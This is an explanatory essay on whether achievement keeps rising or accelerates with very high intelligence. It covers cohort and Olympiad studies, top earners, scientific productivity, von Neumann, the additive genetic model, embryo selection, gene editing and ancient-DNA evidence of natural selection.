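SMPY contains only gifted people, so it can't show whether the relationship between ability and achievement changes at an IQ of 100 or 120. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for such a change in four long-running studies of ordinary people: two American surveys of young people that began in 1979 and 1997, the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study and the British Cohort Study. The 48,558 participants took ability tests in youth.

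Across many outcomes in education, work, health and social life, a curve almost never predicted results noticeably better than a straight line. Most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or had practically no relation to it. According to a summary on the forum of the test company RIOT IQ, the few thresholds explained less than 1% more of the variance and didn't reappear from one study to the next.

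This is strong evidence against a threshold at an IQ of 120, and it shows that returns continue at a roughly constant rate across most of the population. It is much weaker evidence about the top. A representative sample of 48,558 people includes about 486 in the top 1% and about five at the 1-in-10,000 level. Even if returns rose steeply among those five, the overall curve would hardly change. Ordinary outcomes such as years of schooling also have ceilings, which leave little room for a very able person to do exceptionally well.

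### Mathematical Olympiad scores

The International Mathematical Olympiad allows much finer distinctions among very able people, at least in mathematics. Each country can send up to six school pupils, who try to solve six difficult problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. The average score was 16 out of 42, with a standard deviation of 11.

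Comparing people from the same country and the same year, they found that each additional point went with:

- a rise of 1 percentage point in the chance of a doctorate in mathematics;
- 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations;
- a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of speaking at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a mark of high standing in the field;
- a rise of 0.03 percentage points in the chance of a Fields Medal, often described as the Nobel Prize of mathematics.

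Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. These results are clear evidence that achievement keeps rising with ability, even among people who were already exceptional.

The evidence for accelerating returns is less clear. If each point adds 2.6% to publications and 4.3% to citations, the gains compound, and someone with a perfect score would have about three times the publications and six times the citations of someone with no points. But only about 22% of participants got a doctorate in mathematics, so much of this increase probably reflects who became a mathematician rather than how much each mathematician achieved. The percentages are also approximate, because many people had no publications and Agarwal and Gaule therefore added one to everyone's publication count before taking logarithms. Rescaling the points would also change the curve.

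Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten top-ranked doctoral programmes. The gap in publications was much smaller. They suggest that talent may matter more for exceptional than for routine research.

Constant returns can also produce a gap of this size. Suppose that mathematical achievement follows a bell curve and that 1 in 1,000 graduates of the top programmes is good enough for a Fields Medal. If gold medallists have the same curve with an average 1.4 SDs higher, 5% of them are good enough, which is fifty times the graduates' rate. A moderately higher average makes a group much more likely to produce people above a very high threshold, even when each step in ability adds the same amount of achievement. The number of Fields Medallists is also tiny, at roughly nine people,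 or about 0.2% of the participants.

Participants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to get a doctorate in mathematics than participants from rich countries with the same score. This gap is equivalent to scoring about 14 points lower at the Olympiad, which is more than one SD. Agarwal and Gaule also report that participants from low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations, but these figures are differences in logarithms. The actual percentage differences are about 29% and 43%.

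Agarwal and Gaule can't say how much of this gap comes from worse universities, lack of money or different career preferences. Pupils in poorer countries might also train harder for the contest, which would make their scores overstate their ability, but Agarwal and Gaule note that training facilities are probably better in rich countries. Whatever the cause, people with the same measured ability had quite different results in different surroundings. Agarwal and Gaule estimate that if participants from all countries had produced research at the rich-country rate, the whole group would have had about 10% more publications and 17% more citations.

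An Olympiad score is an imperfect measure of research ability because it partly reflects practice, and because contest problems have known solutions that a pupil can find in a few hours. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, a forum post, quotes the number theorist Goro Shimura, who thought that young people serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad. If contest skill only partly overlaps with research ability, the measured returns are probably too low.

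### Do top earners break the pattern?

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) used records for 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a cognitive test for compulsory military service. Better-paid men had higher average scores, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average ability stayed at about 1 SD above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

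Job prestige showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability, according to Linköping University (2023).

However, Keuschnigg and colleagues measured how able high earners are. The threshold hypothesis is about how much more people achieve as their ability rises, and the two can differ completely. Take 100 people of high ability and 1,000 of average ability:

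| | Number of people | Earn over €60,000 | Earn over €200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High ability | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Average ability | 1,000 | 20 | 2 |

Half of the people earning more than €60,000 have high ability, and so do half of those earning more than €200,000, so average ability doesn't rise between the two income levels. But a person of high ability is ten times as likely as a person of average ability to reach either level. The ability of top earners can therefore plateau even if the returns to ability are large, and even if they accelerate.

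Marko Terviö disputes the plateau in *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*. He finds that the relation between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top, both when he averages earnings by ability and when he averages ability by earnings. The shape of the relation at the top is therefore still unsettled.

Pay is also a poor measure of achievement. A very able scientist may choose an academic salary, and a man with rich parents may inherit a company. According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), the researchers think luck and family background probably play a large part at the top. The study covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills. Its result is good evidence that very high pay isn't a sign of very high intelligence, but it doesn't show whether the returns to intelligence continue, accelerate or stop.

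### The laureates Terman missed, and the late developers

In the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman began a study that followed Californian schoolchildren with high IQs through life. He tested two boys who later won Nobel Prizes in physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, and turned both away because their scores were too low. People often cite this as proof that IQ tests can't identify scientific genius.

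Lubinski and Benbow blame the choice of test. Terman used the Stanford–Binet, which relied heavily on verbal questions, and they are sure that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both boys. One child whom SMPY identified through his maths score won a Fields Medal at 31. Lubinski and Benbow add that modern talent searches still miss about half of the top 1% in spatial ability, because the SAT doesn't measure it.

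Terman could have missed future laureates even with a good test, because so many more children fall below a high cut-off than above it. If children in the top 1% are ten times as likely as other children to win a Nobel Prize, 91% of laureates will come from the other 99%. If they are a hundred times as likely, about half will. Terman's sample was also poorly suited to studying the effects of extreme ability, because only about one person in a hundred in a group from the top 1% is at the 1-in-10,000 level. The missed laureates are evidence that the selection was imperfect, and they don't count for or against continued or accelerating returns.

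The same arithmetic applies to *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a review of evidence on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. It covers 19 datasets with 34,839 adult world-class performers, according to aritang's *Recent review article on Science*. The abstract, as quoted in Farrelly's *Science Study on Top Performers* (2025), describes young stars and later world-class adults as "largely two discrete populations". The young stars tended to specialise early and improve quickly, while the best adults more often practised several disciplines and improved gradually.

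Early stars can be much more likely than other young performers to reach world class even if few world-class adults were early stars. For example, if early stars make up 1% of young performers and are ten times as likely as the others to reach world class, 91% of world-class adults will not have been early stars. The small overlap between the two groups therefore doesn't show that early ability hardly matters.

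Comparisons within the elite can have the same selection problem as the graduate-school example. An adult who reached world class after a slow start must have had some other advantage, such as persistence, so slow starters who reach the top will look unusually good. This could make early success look unhelpful, or even harmful, among the best adults. In RPTU's *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, Güllich uses the findings to recommend that adults support young people in two or three disciplines. The advice may be sound, but a pattern among people who reached the top can't show that broader practice got them there.

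The review also deals mainly with early performance, which depends on training and physical maturity as well as ability. A 12-year-old chess champion may be ahead simply because they started at four. Güllich and colleagues therefore give good reason not to treat early performance as a reliable sign of later greatness, but their results do not show that returns to ability continue or accelerate.

### Why is scientific output so unequal?

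A different kind of evidence comes from the distribution of scientific output. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted scientists' publications and found that the number of authors with $n$ papers was roughly

$$N(n) = \frac{N(1)}{n^2}$$

For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. This pattern, known as Lotka's law, differs sharply from the bell curve of IQ scores. Small differences in ability may compound into large differences in output, but the contrast between the two distributions does not prove that they do.

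The conclusion doesn't follow, because the Matthew effect, in which success brings more success, can produce much the same distribution among people of equal ability. Suppose that each new paper goes to an existing author with a probability proportional to the number of papers that author already has, and that a small share goes to newcomers. The share of authors with $n$ papers then approaches

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{n(n+1)}$$

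Half of researchers have one paper, a sixth have two, and about 1 in 110 has ten. For large $n$, the share with $n$ papers falls off as in Lotka's law.

Shockley's multiplied factors produce a log-normal distribution whether they represent skills, luck or the size of a laboratory's budget. The head of a large laboratory may also put her name on papers by twenty students. The shape of the distribution is therefore not evidence that returns to ability continue or accelerate.

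Luck alone doesn't explain why some scientists produce more than others, because the most productive tend to remain so. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) describe earlier work by Turner and Mairesse on 497 French physicists, in which 66% of the most productive quarter stayed in that quarter from 1986 to 1997. If output were pure luck, about 25% would have stayed. Something lasting distinguishes productive scientists, but it could be a well-equipped laboratory as easily as greater ability.

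Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, tried to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. They studied the publications of 2,887 physicists, along with data from other fields, and found that a scientist's most influential paper was equally likely to be their first, their last or any in between. The biggest success often comes early only because scientists tend to publish more when they are young.

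Their model gives each scientist a constant, $Q$, and gives each paper a random amount of luck, $p$. The impact of a paper, which they measure by its citations, is

$$c = Q\,p$$

A scientist with twice the $Q$ gets twice the citations for a paper with the same luck. Publishing more also helps, because it gives more chances of a large $p$. For example, if the natural logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve with an SD of 1, writing 100 papers instead of 10 typically multiplies the impact of a scientist's best paper by about 2.6. Doubling $Q$ would multiply it by 2.

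The random position of the best paper counts against one version of cumulative advantage, in which each success makes later papers more influential. If that were true, the best paper would tend to come late in the sequence and $Q$ would rise during a career, but Sinatra and colleagues found that $Q$ stayed constant. A scientist with an early advantage, such as training with a famous supervisor, could still get more citations throughout their career.

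$Q$ is therefore a measure of lasting success in getting citations, and ability is only one possible cause of it. The model would fit equally well whether $Q$ rose slowly with intelligence, rose steeply or was unrelated to it. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a measure of ability from before the career began, such as an Olympiad score. In Agarwal and Gaule's data, expected publications rise about threefold from the lowest possible score to the highest, whereas Shockley found some researchers publishing fifty times as fast as others. Most of the spread in Shockley's data probably comes from things that a contest score at 18 doesn't measure.

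## Is a von Neumann part of the ordinary human range, and could people go beyond it?

John von Neumann (1903–1957) has no known IQ score, so any figure attached to his name is a guess based on his achievements. Using that guess as evidence that a very high IQ leads to great achievements would be circular. The evidence about him is his published work and the recollections of people who knew him.

### What von Neumann's record shows

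Von Neumann's published work is the firmer evidence. Halmos (1973), in *The Legend of John von Neumann*, counted more than 150 papers, about 60 in pure mathematics, 60 in applied mathematics and 20 in physics. At 20, von Neumann published the definition of ordinal numbers that mathematicians still use. He proved the central theorem of game theory in 1928, and his 1932 book gave quantum mechanics a precise mathematical form. After 1940 he worked mainly on shock waves, weapons, weather and computers. Bochner (1958), in *John von Neumann*, describes him as a mathematician by career with close links to theoretical physics and, to a lesser extent, economics.

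His knowledge had gaps, though. Halmos, his former assistant, remembered that von Neumann didn't recognise the standard diagram of a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut), which most graduate students knew.

Von Neumann also often started from other people's ideas. *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958) traces his game theory to a paper by Émile Borel and his partial solution of one of David Hilbert's famous problems to a construction by Alfréd Haar. Ulam, a mathematician and his friend for 25 years, thought von Neumann lacked some self-confidence because he admired intuitive discovery and believed others had more of a gift for it. Eugene Wigner, a Nobel laureate in physics who knew both von Neumann and Einstein, considered Einstein's mind deeper and more original. So von Neumann's colleagues didn't all place him at the top of a single scale.

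They did agree about his speed. George Pólya, who taught him in Zurich, recalled that if he mentioned an unsolved problem in a lecture, von Neumann was likely to bring him the solution soon afterwards. Halmos described a lecture in which von Neumann paused to check whether four mathematical cases could all occur. He finished in about two seconds, while listeners who had studied the subject with him needed about ten. This is the closest these memoirs come to a measurement, and it suggests he was about five times as fast as trained mathematicians. But he had largely created the subject, so the comparison probably overstates his advantage on unfamiliar problems.

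Many of the more famous stories about von Neumann are unreliable. Halmos repeated the ones about him dividing eight-digit numbers in his head at age six, memorising a column of the telephone book at sight, and the fly and the two cyclists, but warned that a lot of the stories were "undocumented and unverifiable". Herman Goldstine, who worked with von Neumann on computers, reported that he recited the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* for more than ten minutes when asked. According to Norman Macrae's biography, von Neumann had deliberately memorised that passage years earlier to improve his English. Remembering it for so long is still impressive, but it isn't evidence that he could recall everything he read.

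Halmos emphasised von Neumann's clear thinking and hard work, and didn't think that speed or memory made him great. When the two wrote a paper together, von Neumann's revisions helped it grow from 12 typed pages to about 30. Halmos described his greatness as the human kind, meaning that von Neumann did what everyone can do, only much better. This judgement, from someone who observed him closely, supports the view that von Neumann was at the extreme end of the ordinary human range, but no one could test it.

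### What Budapest contributed

Von Neumann was one of several famous scientists, including Wigner, Leo Szilard and Edward Teller, who grew up in Budapest at about the same time and became known as the Martians. Oxford University Press' *Beyond Budapest* counts seven future Nobel laureates among the graduates of Hungary's high schools in this period. It attributes their success to the emancipation of Hungary's Jews, which opened careers in science and engineering to them, and to competition between new secular schools and older religious ones. *The Making of Modern Hungarian Mind* also credits the reorganisation of secondary schools after 1867.

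One exceptional school can't explain the whole group. In an interview for Voices of the Manhattan Project, William Lanouette said that Wigner and von Neumann went to the Lutheran Gymnasium, Teller to an experimental school called the Minta, and Szilard to a technical school after eight years of tutoring at home. Teller remembered Szilard as a pupil at the Minta, so it is uncertain where Szilard went to school.

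Von Neumann's advantages went far beyond good schooling. His father was a wealthy banker, and the family employed governesses and private teachers. According to Ulam, the schoolteacher László Rátz told von Neumann's father that ordinary mathematics lessons would waste the boy's time. The mathematician Michael Fekete then tutored him, and the two wrote a paper together before von Neumann was 18.

Ulam thought European pupils were two or three years ahead of American ones in specialised subjects, perhaps because their schools were more intensive. But he considered von Neumann exceptional among European prodigies. Von Neumann's two younger brothers grew up in the same wealthy home and didn't become famous mathematicians. His surroundings probably helped him a great deal, but they weren't enough by themselves.

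Even a modest benefit from schooling could produce many more people at the extreme. On a normal curve, raising a group's average by half an SD makes people at least 5 SD above the old average about 12 times as common, and raising it by a full SD makes them about 110 times as common. A city could therefore produce a cluster of outstanding scientists without dramatically improving most pupils' results.

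This calculation works for anything that raises the average, so the cluster doesn't prove that the schools were responsible. Budapest attracted ambitious families, its best schools selected able pupils, and the scientists later helped one another abroad. Von Neumann told Ulam that the causes were cultural, mentioning a feeling of extreme insecurity and the need to produce something unusual or face extinction. He couldn't make the explanation precise, and a few famous careers aren't enough to test it.

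### How many people should be this able?

The normal curve gives these expected numbers for a world of 8 billion people:

| Distance above the mean | IQ | Rarity | People expected | People expected above the same IQ if the SD is 5% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | about 2,300 | about 7,700 |
| 6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | about 8 | about 44 |

The world had about 1.6 billion people when von Neumann was a baby. On a normal curve, about 460 of them would be above 5 SD and one or two above 6 SD. These counts don't establish that he was simply one of the people the curve predicts, because test makers impose the normal curve on IQ scores and nobody has checked it against real ability this far from the mean. Even a small error in the assumed spread changes the count several-fold, as the last column shows. We also can't tell which row von Neumann belongs in, because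 we have no score for him.

The fact that there was only one von Neumann doesn't show that he was outside the ordinary human range either. Hundreds of people should have been above 5 SD, but most of them would never have had a chance to become famous. Most children in 1903 received little schooling, and a great career also requires interest, effort and opportunity.

The data couldn't rule out a rare, separate kind of mind. Suppose 1 person in 100 million has an unusual trait that puts them far outside the normal curve. About 80 such people would be alive today, but a norm sample of 2,200 children, like the Wechsler test's, would have only about a 1 in 45,000 chance of including one.

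Von Neumann might also have had a rare combination of less rare traits. If reasoning ability, memory and capacity for work were unrelated, only about 1 person in 400 million would be more than 3 SD above average on all three. Today's world would contain about 20 such people, and none of them would need an IQ much above 145. If this explanation is right, von Neumann was at the extreme of the ordinary human range, but his achievements would be poor evidence about the returns to IQ alone.

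### Does one number still describe people at the top?

A high average across several mental abilities is rarer when those abilities are less strongly correlated. For three normally distributed abilities, about 1 person in 2 million averages at least 4 SD above the mean if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation is 0.2, about 1 in 400 million does.

The psychologist Charles Spearman, who introduced g, noticed in the 1920s that test scores were less closely correlated among abler children. In his data, the average correlation was about 0.47 among ordinary children and 0.78 among children whom schools then classed as mentally deficient. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. The law concerns how much of the variation in test scores g explains, not how much achievement extra ability produces.

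If the law is right, two people with very high IQs are likely to differ more in their particular strengths than two people with low IQs. One might be brilliant at algebra and the other at languages. The Infinitesimal also lists a difference in the structure of IQ between the high and low ends as a difficulty in interpreting it. Under the law, von Neumann's breadth would be more unusual than the correlations in the general population suggest. Ulam similarly wrote that, in mathematics, von Neumann combined abilities rarely found in the same mind.

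Researchers disagree about whether the law is real. Detterman and Daniel reported in 1989 that correlations between subtests were about twice as high in the lowest-scoring groups as in the highest. Blum and Holling's 2017 meta-analysis also supported a decline in these correlations as ability rises. But Murray, Dixon and Johnson showed in 2013 that skewed test scores can create the pattern artificially. If a test is too easy, the most able people all score near the maximum, so the test can't measure how their abilities vary together. A test that is too hard can bunch low scores near the minimum in the same way and hide a real effect.

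Range restriction also lowers correlations. If two tests have a correlation of 0.49 in the whole population because each has a correlation of 0.7 with g, their correlation falls to about 0.08 among people in the top 1% or the bottom 1% on g. A fair test of the law therefore has to compare high and low groups with an equal spread of ability, using tests that suit both. The evidence favours some decline across the ordinary range, but it is too thin to show how large the decline is at von Neumann's level.

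### The additive model and Hsu's argument

The physicist Stephen Hsu, who co-founded a company that tests embryos, argued in 2014 that people could be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. His argument starts from the additive model, in which each genetic variant raises or lowers a trait by a fixed amount, whatever other variants a person carries:

$$G = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \beta_j x_j$$

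Here $x_j$ is the number of copies of variant $j$ that a person has (0, 1 or 2) and $\beta_j$ is the effect of each copy. If there were 10,000 variants with equal effects, each with a frequency of 50%, the average person would have 10,000 of the 20,000 possible favourable copies. The number would vary by chance between people with an SD of about 71, so someone with a genetic value 6 SD above average would have about 10,424 favourable copies, or 52% of the total.

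A person with all 20,000 favourable copies would be 141 genetic SDs above average. If genes account for half of the variance in IQ, that is 100 SDs on the IQ scale, or 1,500 points. Hsu gave the same rough figure. No such person has existed because inheriting that many favourable copies by chance is practically impossible. The geneticist David Reich has also said that there is "more room at the top".

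This headroom depends on the assumptions but remains large under many of them. If each favourable variant already has a frequency of 90%, the maximum falls from 141 genetic SDs to 47. With 1,000 variants instead of 10,000, each at 50%, it is 45. An IQ of 1,500 has no meaning as a ranking, however, because IQ expresses how rare a score is. The calculation shows that human populations contain far more favourable variants than any one person carries, but it doesn't show how much better a person with all of them would think.

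The main weakness is the assumption that effects keep adding up. Suppose the true relation bends slightly, so that someone with a genetic value of $G$ SDs has an actual ability of

$$A = G - 0.05\,G^2$$

Among ordinary people, the bend would account for only about 0.5% as much variance as the straight-line part, so a researcher could easily miss it. Yet ability would peak at 5 SD, when $G$ is 10, and further "favourable" variants would reduce it. If the coefficient were 0.02 instead, ability would peak at 12.5 SD, far beyond any known person. Evidence that effects add up within the normal range therefore can't show where they stop adding up.

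Animal breeding is the best evidence that traits can move far beyond their original range. At the same age, broiler chickens from 2005 weighed more than four times as much as those from 1957. But breeders made this change over many generations and could check the surviving birds each time. Fast-growing broilers also suffer from leg and heart problems. Body weight may be a poor guide to the effects of changing many genetic variants that influence the brain.

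### What embryo selection could add

Embryo selection is a much smaller step. Parents using IVF have several embryos tested and implant the one with the highest polygenic score. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how much this could raise IQ. The expected gain is

$$\text{gain} = i_n \times \sigma$$

where $i_n$ is how many SDs the best of $n$ embryos is expected to be above their average, and $\sigma$ is the SD of predicted IQ among them. Shulman and Bostrom used a $\sigma$ of 7.5 points. This is roughly what a perfect predictor would give if additive genetic differences account for half of the variance in IQ, since siblings differ by only about half as much genetic variance as the general population.

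Real predictors are much less accurate. They also perform worse within families, where parents would use them, because part of their accuracy in the population comes from family background. Comparing siblings removes most of this influence, since chance decides which variants each child inherits from the same parents. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* notes that this process is sometimes called the Mendelian lottery.

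*Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* reports that about half of polygenic scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. Comparing siblings reduced predictive power less for height and body-mass index.

A newer score did considerably better. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested it on 4,642 pairs of siblings in the UK Biobank, a large health study. A difference of one SD in the score corresponded to a difference of 0.406 SDs on a short reasoning test in the population and 0.355 SDs between siblings, so about 88% of the effect remained within families. The score explained 16.4% of the variance in test results in the population, while earlier scores had explained no more than 10%. It may have done better within families partly because it left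 out data on years of education, which predict less well between siblings.

The short reasoning test is noisy, with a reliability of only about 0.61. After correcting for this and combining the results with those of 736 American sibling pairs, the researchers estimated that each SD of the score raises general ability by 0.448 SDs, or 6.7 IQ points. The correction is reasonable for embryo selection, because parents would care about a child's ability rather than the result of one short test, but it makes the estimated gain depend on an estimate of the test's reliability.

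Others can't fully check the new score because the researchers withheld its exact method and weights, citing its use in a commercial product. One of the journal's three reviewers strongly recommended rejecting the paper over this withholding. The researchers repeated their analyses with a score built largely from published methods, which supports the general approach but doesn't verify the commercial score's accuracy.

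Taking the reported accuracy at face value, $\sigma$ would be about 4.75 points rather than 7.5. The expected gains are then:

| Selection | Shulman and Bostrom (2014) | With the accuracy reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 points | 15.4 points |

The older education-based score, which explained about 6% of the variance, would give a much smaller gain. If its effect halves within families, choosing the best of ten embryos adds only 2 to 3 points. All these figures assume that every embryo could lead to a healthy birth, and an IVF cycle usually produces far fewer than 100 usable embryos.

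Gains of this size would leave a typical family's children far from the top of the human range. But if every family gained 7 points, the whole population would move up by about half an SD, and people above the old 5 SD mark would become about 12 times as common. Selection could therefore produce many more people like the most able alive today without producing anyone more able.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered repeated selection. Scientists would turn stem cells from the chosen embryo into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again without waiting for anyone to grow up. If they chose the best of ten embryos each time, Shulman and Bostrom estimated a gain of less than 65 IQ points after five rounds and less than 130 after ten. Those gains would exceed the known human range, but the technology doesn't exist for human reproduction. The process would also depend on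 the additive model working far outside the data, and there would be no adults to test between rounds.

### The 2025 exchange over "superbabies"

In February 2025, a LessWrong post called *How to Make Superbabies* argued that gene editing could achieve much more than embryo selection. Selection has diminishing returns because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far. In the table, going from 10 to 100 embryos adds less than the first ten do. Under the additive model, every successful edit adds its full effect.

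In the example with 10,000 equal variants, each favourable copy is worth about 0.15 IQ points, so 500 correct edits would add 75 points. Real effects are unequal, and an editor would start with the largest. But the estimate assumes that the editor knows which variants cause differences in IQ.

Jan Christian Refsgaard's reply, *Statistical Challenges with Making Super IQ Babies*, made this one of its main objections. A GWAS usually identifies a stretch of DNA containing many variants that are inherited together. An embryo normally inherits the whole stretch, so selection works even if nobody knows which variant matters. But editing the wrong variant does nothing. If only one in five edits in the example hits a causal variant, the gain from 500 edits falls from 75 points to 15. The largest estimated effects also tend to be overestimates, unless researchers correct for this.

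Good prediction between siblings is strong evidence that something in an inherited stretch of DNA affects ability, but it doesn't show which variant in the stretch is responsible. The 2026 result is therefore much more encouraging for embryo selection than for editing. Supporters of editing can reply that statistical methods narrow down the likely causes and that an editor could target only the clearest cases. That would mean fewer wasted edits, but it would also leave fewer variants to change.

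The weights depend on context, as their lower accuracy in people of other ancestries shows. The Infinitesimal reports that one score trained on British participants explained 2.6% of the variance in IQ in a separate British sample but only 0.6% among people from Poland. Some of the drop probably occurs because correlations between neighbouring variants differ between populations, and some because their environments differ. The score in the 2026 paper kept about 66% of its effect among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, although the second estimate came from only 136 people. These drops in accuracy give no information about differences in average ability between the groups.

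A variant can also affect several traits at once. Earlier genetic studies linked autism and anorexia to variants that raise cognitive scores, so changing hundreds of these variants might have unwanted effects. Such trade-offs could be one reason the variants haven't spread to everyone.

The 2026 results are reassuring within the ordinary range. Among roughly 6,000 American children of European ancestry, those with higher scores had fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like symptoms and slightly fewer sleep problems, and the researchers found no increase in autistic traits. But the children were only nine or ten, and many psychiatric conditions appear later. They also inherited their variants in the ordinary way, so the results can't rule out harm from changing hundreds of variants in one embryo.

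## What does ancient DNA show about selection over the last 10,000 years?

Until recently, there was little direct evidence that natural selection had shifted human cognition within the last few thousand years. Most geneticists thought that selection had done little for several hundred thousand years except remove harmful mutations. One reason, as Reich explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast, was that the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, yet almost no variant is present in everyone in one group and absent from the other. Strong, steady selection over that time should have produced many such variants.

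DNA from ancient skeletons lets geneticists directly track how the frequencies of genetic variants changed over time, but the first results were modest. A 2015 scan found 12 places in the genome (loci) with clear signs of selection. *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* (Irving-Pease et al., 2024) used more than 1,600 ancient genomes and found only 21.

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, April 2026) reported 479 instances of directional selection. The team compared 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years, including 10,016 with new data, with 6,438 living people. Ancient DNA is usually fragmentary, so the researchers filled the gaps by using complete modern genomes to learn which variants tend to occur together. This gave them 9.7 million variants to test.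 A 2024 preprint of the same work, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *How has human DNA evolved?* (2024), used 8,433 ancient people.

### Separating selection from migration

Akbari and colleagues corrected for migrations, such as the arrival of steppe herders in Europe, by measuring how closely each person in the data was related to every other. They used relatedness to predict how common a variant should have been in each person's population, then tested whether knowing when the person lived improved the prediction.

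For example, suppose two communities lived in Britain 500 years apart and had nearly identical ancestry. Based on relatedness alone, a variant should be equally common in both. If its frequency rose from 10% to 11%, drift could easily be the reason. But drift is an unlikely explanation if the variant also became slightly more common in Hungary and Italy, and in other periods, because drift would have made it rarer in about half of these cases.

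The model for variant $j$ in the population of person $i$ is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + s_j t_i + g_{ij}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the frequency of the variant, $\alpha_j$ is a constant that reflects how common the variant is today, $t_i$ is when the person lived, and $s_j$ is the selection coefficient. $g_{ij}$ is the part that relatedness explains, which can differ between people but must be similar for close relatives. The researchers also estimated how much each variant drifts, and used the rest of the genome to set a minimum for that estimate so that they wouldn't mistake drift for selection.

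Each time step in the model is two generations, or 58 years. An $s$ of 1% therefore means that the ratio of gene copies with the variant to copies without it grows by about 1% every 58 years. The model unrealistically assumes that $s$ was the same everywhere and at all times, so the test is likely to miss selection that changed direction.

### How strong must a signal be?

Dividing the estimate of $s$ by its standard error gives a score, $Z$. If the model were exactly right, chance would push $Z$ above 5.45 or below −5.45 for only about 1 in 20 million variants. But the squared scores were typically 4.75 times as large as expected by chance. Either the model omits something that inflates them, or selection has affected so much of the genome that most variants show some trace of it.

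The usual remedy is to shrink all the scores until the typical variant looks neutral. That would have raised the threshold from 5.45 to about 11.9. Akbari and colleagues rejected this remedy because they found that most of the genome is near a variant with signs of selection, which leaves few neutral variants to use as a baseline.

They set the threshold with GWAS results instead. Selection can favour a variant only if it affects some trait, so selected variants should turn up in GWAS unusually often. The researchers checked 452 traits in the UK Biobank, and variants with higher selection scores were more likely to be associated with at least one of them. At a $Z$ of 8.23, the rate reached about 5.2 times that of random variants, then levelled off. If false signals had remained above that score, a stricter threshold would have removed some of them and raised the rate further. The researchers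 therefore concluded that practically all signals above 8.23 are real. By the same reasoning, if a group of signals has a rate of 3.1, halfway between 1 and 5.2, about half of them are real.

The steady removal of harmful mutations could also explain this pattern, because those mutations arise mostly in and around genes, where GWAS also find most of their associations. When Akbari and colleagues allowed for this, the rate levelled off at 2.4 instead of 5.2, but at the same score. In simulations where they knew which variants selection had favoured, the rate also levelled off where the false signals ran out.

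These checks support the threshold, but it is considerably more lenient than the usual remedy, and the count of 479 depends on it. The threshold also relies on the assumption that weakly and strongly selected variants are equally likely to affect a trait that the UK Biobank measures.

### What happened to single variants

The HLA region, a cluster of immune genes on chromosome 6, contains 69 of the 479 loci. Akbari and colleagues found 7,689 loci outside that region when they used a looser threshold, at which half the signals should be false. They therefore project more than 3,800 real cases of selection, but they can't tell which ones they are, and signals close together are hard to count separately.

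The median selection coefficient outside the HLA region was 0.86%. Over 10,000 years, selection of that strength would raise a variant's frequency from about 3% to 13%. Some variants changed in frequency much faster. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease rose from almost 0% to 20% in 4,000 years. A variant that greatly increases the risk of tuberculosis rose to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to 3%, perhaps because tuberculosis had become widespread.

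Directional selection still accounts for only 2.16% of the changes in allele frequency. Drift, migration and fluctuating selection account for the rest. Simon and Coop (2024), in *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift*, also found that directional selection played a relatively small part. Akbari and colleagues argue that this small share can still involve thousands of loci, because the total change in frequencies was so large.

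Few of the strongest signals of selection seem to involve mental traits. The selected variants explained 5.7 times as much of the heritability of immune and blood traits as expected from their number. For psychiatric and neurological traits the ratio was 0.99, and for behavioural traits it was 1.23, which isn't clearly different from 1. But this test would probably miss selection on cognition, because the effects of that selection would be spread thinly over very many variants.

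The large number of selected variants seems hard to reconcile with the near-absence of complete differences between Europeans and East Asians. Akbari and colleagues give two explanations. Selection often changed over time, as it did for the tuberculosis variant, and few variants therefore kept spreading for long enough to reach everyone. Selection in West Eurasia may also have become stronger after people took up farming. The anthropologist John Hawks welcomed the second explanation in *How human evolution has been speeding up*, because he and his colleagues had proposed a similar acceleration almost twenty years earlier.

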